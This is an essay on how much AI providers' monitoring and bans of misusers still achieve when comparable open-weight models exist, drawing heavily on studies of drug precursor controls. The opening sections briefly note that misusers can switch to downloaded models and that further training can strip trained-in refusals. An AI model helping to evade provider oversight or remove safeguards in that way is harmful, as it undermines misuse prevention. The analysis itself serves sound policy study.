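# Does monitoring AI use at the provider still work once comparable open-weight models exist?

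## What a chokepoint control does and how an alternative source weakens it

In provider-side monitoring, an AI company inspects how people use the models it hosts to detect, block or report misuse and ban the users responsible. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on their own computers or those of licensed hosts, and customers send requests over the internet. A model available only this way is called a closed model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections against misuse.

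Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the trained numerical parameters that turn an input into an answer, and run or alter the model on their own machine. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months for hacking ability. Someone whom a provider blocks may therefore be able to switch to an open-weight model. AI companies are new to the question of how much monitoring still achieves when people can switch, but governments have faced a version of it since the late 1980s, when the United States began to regulate the chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

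### Chokepoints, and why downloaded weights escape them

A chokepoint is a step that many users must pass through and few suppliers control, so rules or monitoring applied there reach most users. In a small town with a single shop that sells alcohol, for example, a law that makes the cashier ask for proof of age reaches nearly every teenager who wants beer, and the authorities need to supervise one cashier instead of several hundred teenagers. Legal scholars call such a cashier a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. The strategy depends on the gatekeeper having something that people cannot easily get elsewhere. If a shop that never asks for proof of age opens just outside the town, the law still binds the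 first cashier but reaches fewer teenagers.

A hosted AI model is a chokepoint because its provider can see all users' requests, change the safeguards (the measures that make a model or service refuse, block or detect harmful use), ban accounts and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the power to withdraw a model with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

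A developer of open weights loses the other three powers too. It receives no requests to inspect and has no accounts to close. It can publish filters alongside the model, but users can leave them switched off, and a modest amount of further training can undo the refusals trained into the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that a developer cannot make users adopt a corrected version. Websites that distribute models can delete a listing, which puts off many casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has kept.

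Companies that publish weights acknowledge that doing so gives up control. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes release as irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, lists gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release as controls that a developer gives up. It also notes that the largest open models need so much computing power and skill that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This limit on misuse is weakened because one professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the result for everyone else.

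### Substitution, displacement and deterrence

People respond to a control in different ways. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) describes the choices of a drug manufacturer who can no longer buy an ingredient. The manufacturer may switch to another chemical or method that does the same job, which is substitution. The manufacturer may also smuggle or steal the original chemical. This is displacement, which means getting the same input or product from a supplier or place that the control does not reach. Some manufacturers leave the business. This is deterrence, which means giving up or never attempting a harmful act because a control raises its cost or risk.

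If a fraudster loses access to Anthropic's Claude, downloading a GLM model instead is substitution, while returning to Claude through a stolen account is displacement. The difference matters for policy because stricter identity checks at Anthropic would hinder the use of stolen accounts but not downloads.

Criminologists have counted how often offenders shift in response to crime prevention, which they call "displacement". The term covers changes of target, method and type of crime as well as place, so their figures include some substitution. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention, which found displacement in 26 per cent of the 572 instances where researchers had looked for it. In 27 per cent, researchers found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell beyond the reach of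 the measure. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* reports displacement in a higher share, 38 of 69 studies. Part of the difference is probably due to counting studies rather than instances, since a study that looks for several kinds of shift counts as positive if it finds one.

I would not carry either number over to AI.

The Center itself warns that offenders may move to places that yield no data, and a model on a private computer is such a place. Its account of which offenders move applies better to AI. Motivation, familiarity with the alternative and its nearness all affect whether someone moves. A casual shoplifter will not cross the county to steal from a less guarded supermarket, while a career criminal may take the trouble to learn a new technique. A downloadable model is near to everyone with an internet connection, but it is unfamiliar to someone who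 has only typed into a chat window.

### How much of the effect remains

The offset is the share of a control's effect that substitution and displacement cancel. It gives a simple formula:

Remaining effect = effect with no alternative × (1 − offset)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's bans would prevent 100 frauds if no other model existed, but 40 of the 100 would-be fraudsters switch to a new open-weight model. If they succeed as often as they would have with the closed model, the offset is 0.4 and the bans still prevent 60 frauds. If the open model is less capable and only half of them succeed, the offset is 0.2 and the bans prevent 80. Counting the people who switch therefore overstates the loss whenever the alternative works less well for them. CREST similarly says of crime in general that displacement does not show that a measure failed, and that it is more useful to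 compare the harm the measure produced with the harm it prevented, which few studies report. In 13 evaluations where the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing could compare the crime that moved elsewhere with the crime prevented, it found that the amount that moved tended to be smaller.

The offset can fall below zero when a diffusion of benefits adds to the control's effect. It could also exceed one if a control pushed people towards something more harmful than what they had left. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, comes close to arguing this about AI, claiming that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves activity from channels that are at least partly auditable to ones with minimal oversight. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which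 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is decent evidence that people evade restrictions, but it does not establish that they do more harm afterwards.

The formula is hard to apply for two reasons. Once an alternative exists, researchers can rarely observe what the control's effect would be without it, so they have to infer the offset. The offset also changes over time. In the drug studies that Giommoni reviewed, the effects of some chemical controls lasted one to three years, and those of others lasted up to eight.

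### Four jobs of a control

A control can provide information as well as prevent harmful acts. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a study of how states exploit their position in global networks, distinguishes the power to cut an adversary off from the power to learn from what passes through. The United States and its allies had both powers over the messaging system that banks use for transfers. With internet communications, the United States could require companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other states off.

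Monitoring AI use likewise lets a provider block people and watch them. Blocking may keep a person from getting the capability at all, or it may only make the capability harder to get, so that the person gets it later or in a worse form. Watching can reveal who is misusing the product while the misuse is happening, and it can leave evidence for later investigations, such as stored requests and payment records. In the small-town shop, the cashier refuses the sale, so the teenager has to take a bus to the next town. The cashier may also recognise the teenager, and a camera records the visit.

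An alternative source weakens each function of a control differently. Denial is the most fragile, because a single adequate model that anyone can download ends it for everyone able to run that model. The added expense and effort shrink as the alternative becomes cheaper and easier to use, though they seldom reach zero. Revealing misusers depends less on whether an alternative exists than on whether misusers use it, so a provider can still catch people who could have gone elsewhere but didn't. Evidence can remain available even after misusers leave, if the provider has kept its records.

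The jobs can also conflict. A ban serves denial, but if the banned person moves to a model on a private computer, the provider can no longer monitor them. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open models use abuse on comparable hosted systems as an indirect signal of what people do with downloaded ones. This is sensible, but the signal will be biased if the most careful misusers leave the hosted systems first.

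### What "comparable" can mean

In the simplest sense, two models are comparable if they score equally on a test, but the result can depend on the test. In AISI's evaluations, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

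A misuser cares whether an open model is as useful as the closed one for a particular harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what existing technology already makes possible, and judging it separately for each kind of misuse. It found the research of the time insufficient to measure that risk for several kinds, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. The same reasoning applies to monitoring, which can prevent only misuse that people could not carry out without the closed model. The closed model also refuses some requests, while a misuser can use an open model whose refusals have been removed. A weaker open model may therefore already be more useful to some misusers, even if its test scores are lower.

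Models can also be comparable in cost and ease of use, and the evidence on these is mixed. Open models are much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a news report on the AISI tests, but the largest need hardware and expertise that most people lack. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer machines, usually with some loss of ability.

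The answer is therefore likely to differ by type of harm. Writing a passable scam email takes little ability, and once an open model can do it, providers can never again deny scammers that ability. In a long intrusion into a defended network, attackers compete with defenders, and a few months' lead may let defenders with the newer model find and repair weaknesses first. Bengio and colleagues warn that when each release is judged against the last, every step can look small while the total increase in risk becomes large.

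### How far drug chemicals are a fair comparison

Strictly, a precursor is a chemical that becomes part of a drug's structure, as ephedrine does in methamphetamine. Essential chemicals help in production but do not end up in the drug. The word "precursor" often covers both.

Controls on these chemicals closely resemble AI monitoring in the ways that matter for a chokepoint. The chemicals have large legal markets, so a government cannot simply ban them and instead relies on suppliers to keep records, check customers and report suspicious orders. The people it wants to stop are motivated by money and adapt. The comparison is useful above all because researchers have measured the results of these controls for decades, in drug prices, purity and hospital admissions. Giommoni's review covers twelve studies of 26 regulations. It criticises the studies for neglecting other explanations of sudden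 market shifts, but no evidence of that depth exists for AI monitoring.

The comparison is imperfect because chemicals are used up. A manufacturer must buy more for each batch and faces the control each time, so a tighter rule can affect even producers who have been in business for years. Weights need to be copied only once, and a rule introduced after the download does not affect that copy. Someone who has the weights can also share them without losing their own copy, whereas a smuggled drum of solvent supplies one producer until it is empty, and scarcity raises the price for everyone else.

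AI use does resemble the use of chemicals in some ways. Running a model consumes computing time and electricity, and someone who rents the hardware has to keep paying a supplier. Downloaded weights also stay only as capable as they were at release, so a misuser who needs the newest capability must wait for the next open model. But the years of effect found in the drug studies are probably too optimistic an estimate for controls meant to deny people a model that is already public.

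## Controls on wholesale chemical suppliers, 1989 to 2008: large effects that faded

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on drug chemicals and judged 14 of the controls effective and 23 ineffective. Twenty of the studies come from the United States, and 23 deal with methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant. Only three deal with cocaine and one with heroin.

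Controls worked more often at the wholesale level, where a few importers, manufacturers and distributors handle large quantities. Five of the ten wholesale rules were effective, compared with seven of the 25 rules for shops and pharmacies, and even those seven mostly reduced the number of small laboratories without changing the drug's price or purity. Both times the authorities shut down a supplier, it was effective. Even fewer companies operate further up the supply chain. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* listed only four countries with factories that made ephedrine powder: Germany, the Czech Republic, India and China.

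Giommoni and colleagues trace the failures to three causes. Some rules covered chemicals that producers were not using. In 2005, the United States regulated mixtures containing acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin, but heroin producers typically used it pure. Other rules reached only small producers, who buy cold medicine at pharmacies. In the remaining cases, producers found other sources. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules, organised groups bought precursors in neighbouring countries that had not. An earlier review of ten studies, *A systematic review of methamphetamine precursor regulations* (McKetin, Sutherland and colleagues, 2011), also attributed most failures to alternative sources of the chemicals or to imported methamphetamine.

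### How to read an interrupted time series

Nobody has assigned chemical laws to places at random. Instead, 24 of the 26 studies use an interrupted time series, a design that compares the trend of an outcome before and after a dated intervention. In its simplest form the model is

Outcome in month t = a + b·t + c·L + d·m

where L is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards, and m is the number of months since the law took effect. The starting level is a, and b is the trend that already existed. The law's estimated effect consists of c, an abrupt jump or drop, and d, a change in the slope. Delcher and colleagues (2017), in *Supply-Side Disruption in Cocaine Production Associated With Cocaine-Related Maternal and Child Health*, estimated these quantities from monthly counts of hospital stays by mothers and newborns between 2002 and 2013.

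As an invented example, suppose a state's hospitals admit 100 methamphetamine patients in the month a law takes effect, and admissions have been rising by two a month. Without the law, the expected number six months later would be 112. If the hospitals admit 60, the estimated effect is a fall of 52, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 40. Attributing the fall of 52 to the law assumes that admissions would otherwise have kept rising at the same rate.

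James K. Cunningham and colleagues, whose twelve studies Giommoni examined in the earlier review, used a more elaborate version called ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). It allows for seasons, outliers and the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the last. Researchers can also use it to distinguish a lasting shift from a brief shock that decays, which matters here because most of the effects decayed.

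The main danger is that another event at the same time caused the change attributed to the law. Researchers guard against this with comparison series, which track outcomes that the law should not have affected. If methamphetamine admissions fall and heroin admissions do not, a general change in hospital practice is an unlikely cause. The precaution fails if the other event also affected only methamphetamine. Giommoni and colleagues rated most of the studies at low risk of bias on most points, but in seven of the 26 saw a high risk that outside events had influenced the results.

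Timing is another weak point. A sharp change in the month a law takes effect is persuasive only if the researchers chose that month in advance and the law could have worked that fast. Giommoni noticed that Cunningham's team dated Mexico's first restrictions to November 2005 in two studies but added an earlier start date, January 2005, in a third, where that date coincided with a rapid change in the data. Giommoni found no proof of manipulation, but the choice weakens that result.

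### The American laws of 1989, 1995 and 1996–97

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1989 required companies that made, imported, exported or distributed listed chemicals to keep records of their transactions and report suspicious ones. The companies also had to notify the authorities 15 days before large imports and exports. Federal agencies could inspect the records, stop shipments and disqualify customers. The list included ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the main precursors of methamphetamine, but the law exempted medicines that contained them.

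Later rules closed this gap in steps. The rule that Cunningham's team dates to August 1995 covered products with ephedrine as their only active ingredient, but exempted those that combined it with another drug. According to *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized At Clandestine Methamphetamine Laboratories* (2003), an advisory from the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, laboratories changed their choice of precursors "dramatically" soon after record-keeping for ephedrine tablets began, turning to bulk chemicals and other medicines, including those based on pseudoephedrine. The Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act then covered combination products containing ephedrine in October 1996, and products containing pseudoephedrine in October 1997. It still exempted blister packs and other small packages, so small producers could still get precursors from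 pharmacies.

Buyers escaped the controls both by displacement, buying ephedrine as tablets instead of powder, and by substitution, using pseudoephedrine instead of ephedrine. Each time, the government could extend the list to cover the new product, because that product also came from companies it could regulate.

The table shows the estimates of Cunningham's team as reported by Giommoni and colleagues, who do not say what quantity the prices are for. The dollar figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing one law with another. The price and purity estimates are for the continental United States, and the admissions and arrests estimates are for California.

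| Rule | Price | Purity | Hospital admissions | Arrests | Signs of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | +$93 | −17 points | −35% | −44% | Purity began to rise after three years |
| 1995 | +$35 | −68 points | −48% | −51% | Admissions began to rise after six months; arrests stayed lower for up to two years |
| 1996 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | |
| 1997 | +$76 | −29 points | −53% | −60% | Admissions began to rise after a year; arrests partly rebounded after four |

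Giommoni and colleagues suggest that the 1996 rule failed because large producers hardly used the products it covered. The 1997 rule had broad effects, but they varied by place. Hospital admissions fell by 77 per cent in Nevada and 25 per cent in Arizona, while treatment admissions in Texas did not change.

Some of these figures are uncertain. For the 1995 rule, Giommoni's earlier review reports an 18 per cent fall in purity in its text but a fall of 68 percentage points in its table. For 1997, Ponicki and colleagues estimated that Californian arrests fell by 17 per cent, with a further fall of 21 per cent after another year, whereas Cunningham's team had found a fall of 60 per cent. The two teams' estimates of the fall in arrests in 1995 are much closer, at 52 and 51 per cent.

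### Closing a supplier

In mid-1995 the American government shut down a company that was diverting precursors to methamphetamine producers. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) tracked the effects in California on methamphetamine's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and drug tests of people under arrest. They compared the changes with those for other drugs. Hospitals, treatment centres and police forces keep separate records, so a change in how one of them counted cases could not account for all the changes.

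The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent and treatment admissions by 35 per cent. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, and the share of arrested people who tested positive for it fell by 55 per cent. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, though those for alcohol rose slightly. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

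The price stayed high for only four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were back near their earlier levels within 18 months. But methamphetamine use had been rising before the closure and might have kept rising without it, so a return to the old level could still have been a reduction. Producers had therefore made up much of the loss by then, but possibly not all of it.

Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, objected that Cunningham's first study measured the height of the initial spike, when the benefit of such a short disruption depends more on its total effect over time (the area under the curve). If admissions halve at once and then climb back in a straight line over 18 months, the closure has prevented four and a half months' worth of admissions, which is a real gain but far smaller than the initial halving suggests.

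The 1995 closure came only months before the date that Cunningham's team assigned to that year's law. The two teams' estimates are also nearly identical, with falls of 50 and 48 per cent in Californian hospital admissions, 50 and 51 per cent in arrests, and 35 and 39 per cent in treatment admissions. Most likely the two teams measured the same collapse and attributed it to different causes. Giommoni and colleagues count the law and the closure as two effective interventions, so their total of 14 probably contains fewer than 14 independent successes.

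The DEA dates the start of record-keeping on ephedrine tablets to April 1994, more than a year before the market collapsed, which makes the law a less likely cause. Diplomacy may also have contributed. *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990s* (1996), an overview of the DEA's work, describes close cooperation with the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments to stop diversion of the two precursors, and the closure of rogue companies in the United States.

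In March 2007, Mexico closed a larger supplier, Unimed Pharm Chem de México, led by Zhenli Ye Gon. The authorities accused the company of illegally importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine, according to *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption* (Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan, 2016), and seized more than $200 million in cash. Methamphetamine treatment admissions fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas, and both stayed lower into 2008. In the United States, the number of people who had used the drug in the past month fell by 45 per cent, and the number who had used it in the past year fell by 35 per cent. Use partly recovered in 2013 but was still below its earlier level when the data ended in 2014.

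The effect of closing Unimed lasted for years, while the Californian effect faded within 18 months, plausibly because Mexico was removing the alternatives at the same time. It had begun to restrict imports of the precursors in 2005, and in 2007 it announced that it would prohibit them the following year, so a producer who lost Unimed could not easily turn to another Mexican importer. The closure seems to have had a larger effect than the ban. When Mexico prohibited most uses of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008, treatment admissions there fell by only 15 per cent and the American indicators did not move, perhaps because there was little supply left to cut off.

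It is also hard to say which of Mexico's overlapping measures worked. The US Justice Department credited the import restrictions with reducing Mexican production in 2007, the year of the closure. U.S. Pharmacist's *Pseudoephedrine stricter controls in the future*, drawing on the department's figures, reports that the price of a pure gram rose from $150 to $284 that year.

The shortage did not last as long as the fall in use. A later Justice Department report describes an upsurge in Mexican production after producers found ways around the controls. Some had changed precursors, and Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues found in *Mexico's precursor chemical controls* that less potent types of methamphetamine became more common in the United States as the most potent type declined. Lower potency might explain some of the fall in treatment admissions. It is less clear why the number of users stayed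 down until 2014, years after production had recovered, and the closure may not be the whole reason.

### Permanganate, a chemical that cocaine producers could not easily replace

Cocaine producers need an oxidising agent, usually potassium permanganate, which the 1989 Act regulated. Cocaine prices in the United States then rose by 36 per cent, purity fell by 4 per cent and the amount of cocaine seized fell by 28 per cent, which Cunningham's team read as a sign that less was available. The market recovered in one to two years. The same Act ended heroin producers' easy access to acetic anhydride, and the effects on heroin were larger. Its price rose by 93 per cent, its purity fell by 40 per cent and the disruption lasted two to five years.

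Sodium permanganate can directly replace potassium permanganate, and its production and export from the United States surged in the early 2000s. In December 2006 the government regulated it too, requiring distributors to register with the DEA and keep records of large transactions. This time the price of cocaine doubled, its purity fell by 35 per cent, and the number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32 per cent. Cunningham's team found little or no recovery in the market after almost five years, or in the number of users after eight. Delcher and colleagues found a similarly lasting fall in cocaine-related hospital stays by mothers and newborns.

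Giommoni and colleagues attribute the contrast with methamphetamine to how easily producers can adapt. Methamphetamine producers can change their chemicals or methods and move their laboratories, while cocaine and heroin producers have fewer viable substitutes and cannot relocate as readily. On this account, the 2006 rule's effect lasted because the rule closed off the one good replacement.

The account does not explain the first recovery. Cocaine supply returned to normal by about 1991, a decade before the surge in sodium permanganate, so producers must have had some other way around the 1989 Act. They could have used that route again unless it had closed by 2006.

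### How far to believe effects this large

Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the cocaine results "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated" in a commentary. He argued that the study was either wrong or the most important drug policy paper of the century. Efforts to cut drug supply seldom show large, lasting results, but a record-keeping rule for one industrial chemical had apparently reduced the number of cocaine users in a country by about a third.

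Giommoni questions the timing. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca harvest to an American street, so a rule that disrupted processing in December 2006 should have had its full effect around the middle of 2008 or later. But the market changed in 2007. Cunningham's team replies that producers kept no stockpiles of the chemical. This could explain why production fell at once, but not why dealers in New York ran short while earlier shipments were still on their way.

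A change in Colombian drug policy is another possible explanation. In July 2006 Juan Manuel Santos became defence minister and shifted the country's anti-drug effort from destroying coca crops to disrupting production and trafficking. Between 2006 and 2009 cocaine seizures rose by 60 per cent and laboratory closures by 26 per cent. Cunningham's team found no matching change for heroin or marijuana, but that does not rule out this explanation, because a campaign against Colombian cocaine would also have left those drugs largely unaffected.

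The 1989 results have a similar alternative explanation. In August of that year the Medellín cartel had the leading candidate for the Colombian presidency assassinated, and the Colombian and American governments responded with an offensive against cocaine. Reuter and Caulkins point out that emergency department visits involving heroin and marijuana then fell by about a third, as did those involving cocaine. The 1989 Act might explain the fall for heroin but not for marijuana, which is produced without precursor chemicals. Something else was reducing drug emergencies, or the recording of them, and it may account for some or even most of the 35 per cent fall in methamphetamine admissions. However, Cunningham's team found no fall in marijuana arrests, which counts against this explanation.

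The evidence for the later American laws is stronger under the same check. National emergency visits involving methamphetamine fell by 31 per cent in the year after the 1995 rule and by 33 per cent after the 1997 one, while visits for other drugs rose slightly. Other indicators were mixed. In San Diego the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996, but after the 1997 rule San Diego was the only one of five western cities where the share fell. National price data showed no rise in 1995, the year Dobkin and Nicosia found that the Californian price had tripled. A four-month spike in one state could easily disappear in quarterly national figures, but the 1997 effect may have been modest.

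The evidence is strongest for the 1995 collapse, which two teams found in several kinds of records, whatever its exact cause. It is weaker for 1989 and weakest for the claim that the 2006 permanganate rule suppressed cocaine use for eight years.

Caulkins proposed replicating the studies, examining other countries and gathering other kinds of evidence, such as interviews. Other countries would be especially useful because all cocaine comes from South America, so if the permanganate rule reduced production there, prices should have jumped in Europe too. To separate the rule's effect from that of the Colombian campaign, researchers would need markets that buy mainly from Peru or Bolivia, where Santos had no troops. Giommoni adds that researchers should register their plans before they see the data, so they can't choose a convenient starting date.

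Better American data would also help. Cunningham's team took its cocaine prices and purities from a federal database of drug evidence. Midgette and Reuter (2024) want researchers to regain access to that database. They complain that the federal government makes little effort to collect systematic data on drug markets, even though drug enforcement is an attempt to regulate those markets.

### Which part of a law did the work

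The 1989 Act required suppliers to keep records, report suspicious orders and give advance notice of shipments, which officials could stop. Nearly all the studies measure the effect of such a package as a whole, so they cannot separate the effect of knowing who was buying from the effect of being able to block the sale. The same uncertainty applies to monitoring and bans by AI providers. The two closures suggest that cutting off a large diverter can work without any new rule, but the authorities had to identify each company first, and the studies do not measure how much the records helped them do so.

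None of the 26 studies examines enforcement in depth. A law might disrupt a market just by making legitimate companies more careful about their customers, or it might need frequent inspections and prosecutions. The weak laws may have been badly designed or barely enforced, and the effects of the strong ones may have faded partly because officials lost interest, as well as because producers adapted.

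The burden of these controls is also largely unmeasured. Legitimate manufacturers and patients use nearly all of these chemicals, and Reuter and Caulkins warn that the burden on them may continue long after drug producers have found a way round the rule. A control that looks worthwhile at first could therefore later do more harm than good.

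## Pharmacy limits on cold medicine and the move to Mexican supply

The wholesale laws of the 1990s exempted small packages of cold medicine, so people who made methamphetamine at home could still buy pseudoephedrine at a pharmacy. Congress limited retail sales in 2000, but the drug did not become scarcer. Between 2004 and 2006, first the states and then Congress required shops and pharmacies to control each sale. These rules resemble AI monitoring more closely than the wholesale laws do, because the seller has to pick out a few wrongdoers among many ordinary customers.

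### What the laws required

The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act became federal law in March 2006. According to *Methamphetamine*, a report for Congress (Franco 2007), its main provisions required shops to limit how much cold medicine they sold to each customer, keep a register of buyers and secure their stock. Congress also expected producers to look abroad, so the Act limited imports of methamphetamine precursors and required the Justice and State departments to work with Mexico against smuggling of the drug.

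Federal law limited each customer to nine grams of pseudoephedrine a month, according to *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* (Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham, 2015). That is about three large boxes of tablets. Customers had to show identification, and pharmacies moved the medicine behind the counter.

Some states went further. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Methamphetamine and Precursors* (2025) reports that customers in Alabama must be at least 18 and may buy no more than 3.6 grams a day or 7.5 grams in 30 days. Pharmacies there send their sales data to a state system, which can return an alert to stop the sale if the customer has a drug conviction. Oregon began requiring a doctor's prescription in 2006, and Mississippi in July 2010.

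### Fewer laboratories, but no shortage

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, studied 35 states that introduced their laws at different times. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, but found no evidence of a change in methamphetamine prices, consumption or arrests.

WAMC's 2007 radio report *Mexican 'Ice' Replaces Home-Cooked Meth in U.S* describes this shift in Aurora, Missouri, a town of 8,000 people. Police there used to find a laboratory every month. By 2007 they found about one a year, but they had a new problem with "ice", a crystallised form of the drug that came mostly from large laboratories in Mexico.

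Estimates for individual rules vary widely. The table gives those that Giommoni and colleagues collected.

| Rule | Laboratory seizures | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Laws in 35 states, 2004–06 | −36% | No change |
| Oregon, shop rules, 2005 | −47% | Not measured |
| Oregon, prescription, 2006 | No change | Not measured |
| Mississippi, shop rules, 2005 | −63% | Not measured |
| Mississippi, prescription, 2010 | −50% or −77% | No change |

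The 77 per cent figure comes from Scott Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker's *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription...* (2015). (James K. Cunningham, who led the wholesale studies, is someone else.) They compared Mississippi with a "synthetic Mississippi", a weighted average of other places, chosen so that its laboratory seizures matched the state's just before the law. In the two years after the law, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, compared with 3,403 in the synthetic version. As a check, they repeated the analysis for each of the other states as if it had passed the law, and none showed so large a gap.

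The price did not change, because these laboratories supplied so little of the market. Each made at most 200 doses in a batch, while roughly 80 per cent of the methamphetamine that Americans used came from Mexico. Researchers can count only the laboratories that police find, so the estimate would overstate the law's effect if the Mississippi police had searched less after the law.

Oregon's prescription rule could probably add little, because the shop rules had already removed many of the laboratories. *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi*, a study among the Oregon legislature's papers, goes further and calls the link between the prescription laws and the fall in laboratories spurious in both states. That is plausible for Oregon but hard to reconcile with the synthetic comparison for Mississippi.

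Some outcomes got worse. Giommoni and colleagues report that positive drug screens rose by 14 to 19 per cent after Oklahoma's 2004 law, and that a study of 39 states linked the laws to a rise of about 3 per cent in burglary, larceny and aggravated assault.

The number of small laboratories did not stay down either, as national seizures reached a low in 2007 and then rose. Producers had learned to pay groups of people to each buy a legal quantity of tablets, a practice known as "smurfing". Mexico's 2008 ban on the precursors may also have helped American producers by reducing their competitors' supply.

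The National Institute on Drug Abuse reports 15,256 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2010 and 3,036 in 2017, and credits the restrictions for the drop. But an Associated Press story that VOA carried in 2015 describes an influx of cheap Mexican supplies of the drug just as laboratories were disappearing from the Midwest. Cheap imports alone could have put home producers out of business, so the restrictions may explain only part of this later fall.

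Laboratory counts are a poor guide to methamphetamine supply. Worldwide seizures of the drug tripled between 2014 and 2024 while the number of dismantled laboratories fell by 94 per cent, according to *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, a data page from the United Nations drug agency, UNODC. Production had shifted to larger sites and to countries with weaker controls, and governments had also narrowed their definition of a laboratory.

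### How much of the price effect imports cancelled

Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, estimated how far Mexican supply undid the effects of the 2004–06 laws. They used data on laboratory seizures and methamphetamine prices. Because states introduced their rules on different dates, the study could use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in states that had adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not.

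Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratory seizures fall from 50 to 25 a month in a state with a new law, and from 50 to 45 in states without one. The estimated effect is a fall of 20 a month, because the other five would probably have disappeared anyway. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changes seizures equally in all the states, which is an advantage over an interrupted time series for a single national law. It can still mislead if producers respond to a law by moving to a neighboring state, because seizures there would rise and the law would seem to have prevented laboratories that had only moved.

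The laws reduced seizures most in the middle of the country. Freylejer and Orr interpret this as a sign of imports, because some regions could switch to Mexican supply more easily than others. Near the Mexican border, imports already had most of the market, so the laws had less local production to displace. Far from the border, imports were probably harder to get, which protected some local producers. The middle of the country had substantial local production and imports that could easily replace it.

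Using a model of methamphetamine production, Freylejer and Orr estimated that the laws raised domestic producers' costs by 114 to 190 per cent. Without additional imports, the price could have more than doubled. Instead, it rose by 30 to 35 per cent near the border, where the share of imports grew from around 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent. In the areas farthest away, the price rose by 40 to 55 per cent, and the share of imports grew from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent. Overall, the shift to Mexican supply offset 62 to 83 per cent of the laws' effect on price. This is displacement, since only the supplier changed, though Freylejer and Orr call it import substitution.

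These percentages can go straight into the offset formula. As an illustration, take a control that would have raised the price by 100 per cent if nobody could import more:

100% × (1 − 0.62) = 38%

100% × (1 − 0.83) = 17%

The control would then raise the price by only 17 to 38 per cent.

The offset is estimated from a model, because nobody has observed an American market closed to Mexican methamphetamine. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the finding of Dobkin and colleagues that the price did not change. A price rise of 30 to 55 per cent should probably show up in the records, although prices from undercover purchases and seized drugs are noisy. If Dobkin and colleagues are right, imports cancelled nearly all of the effect. Both studies therefore suggest that imports cancelled more than half of it, which matters more than the exact share.

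Even the price increase that remained may have done little to reduce drug use. Scott Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which demand for methamphetamine barely responded to price. Imports cancelled most of the laws' effect on price but none of their effect on the number of American laboratories, because a dealer who buys from Mexico does not need a laboratory. Similarly, an AI company could see a type of misuse disappear from its own service while the harm to victims stays the same.

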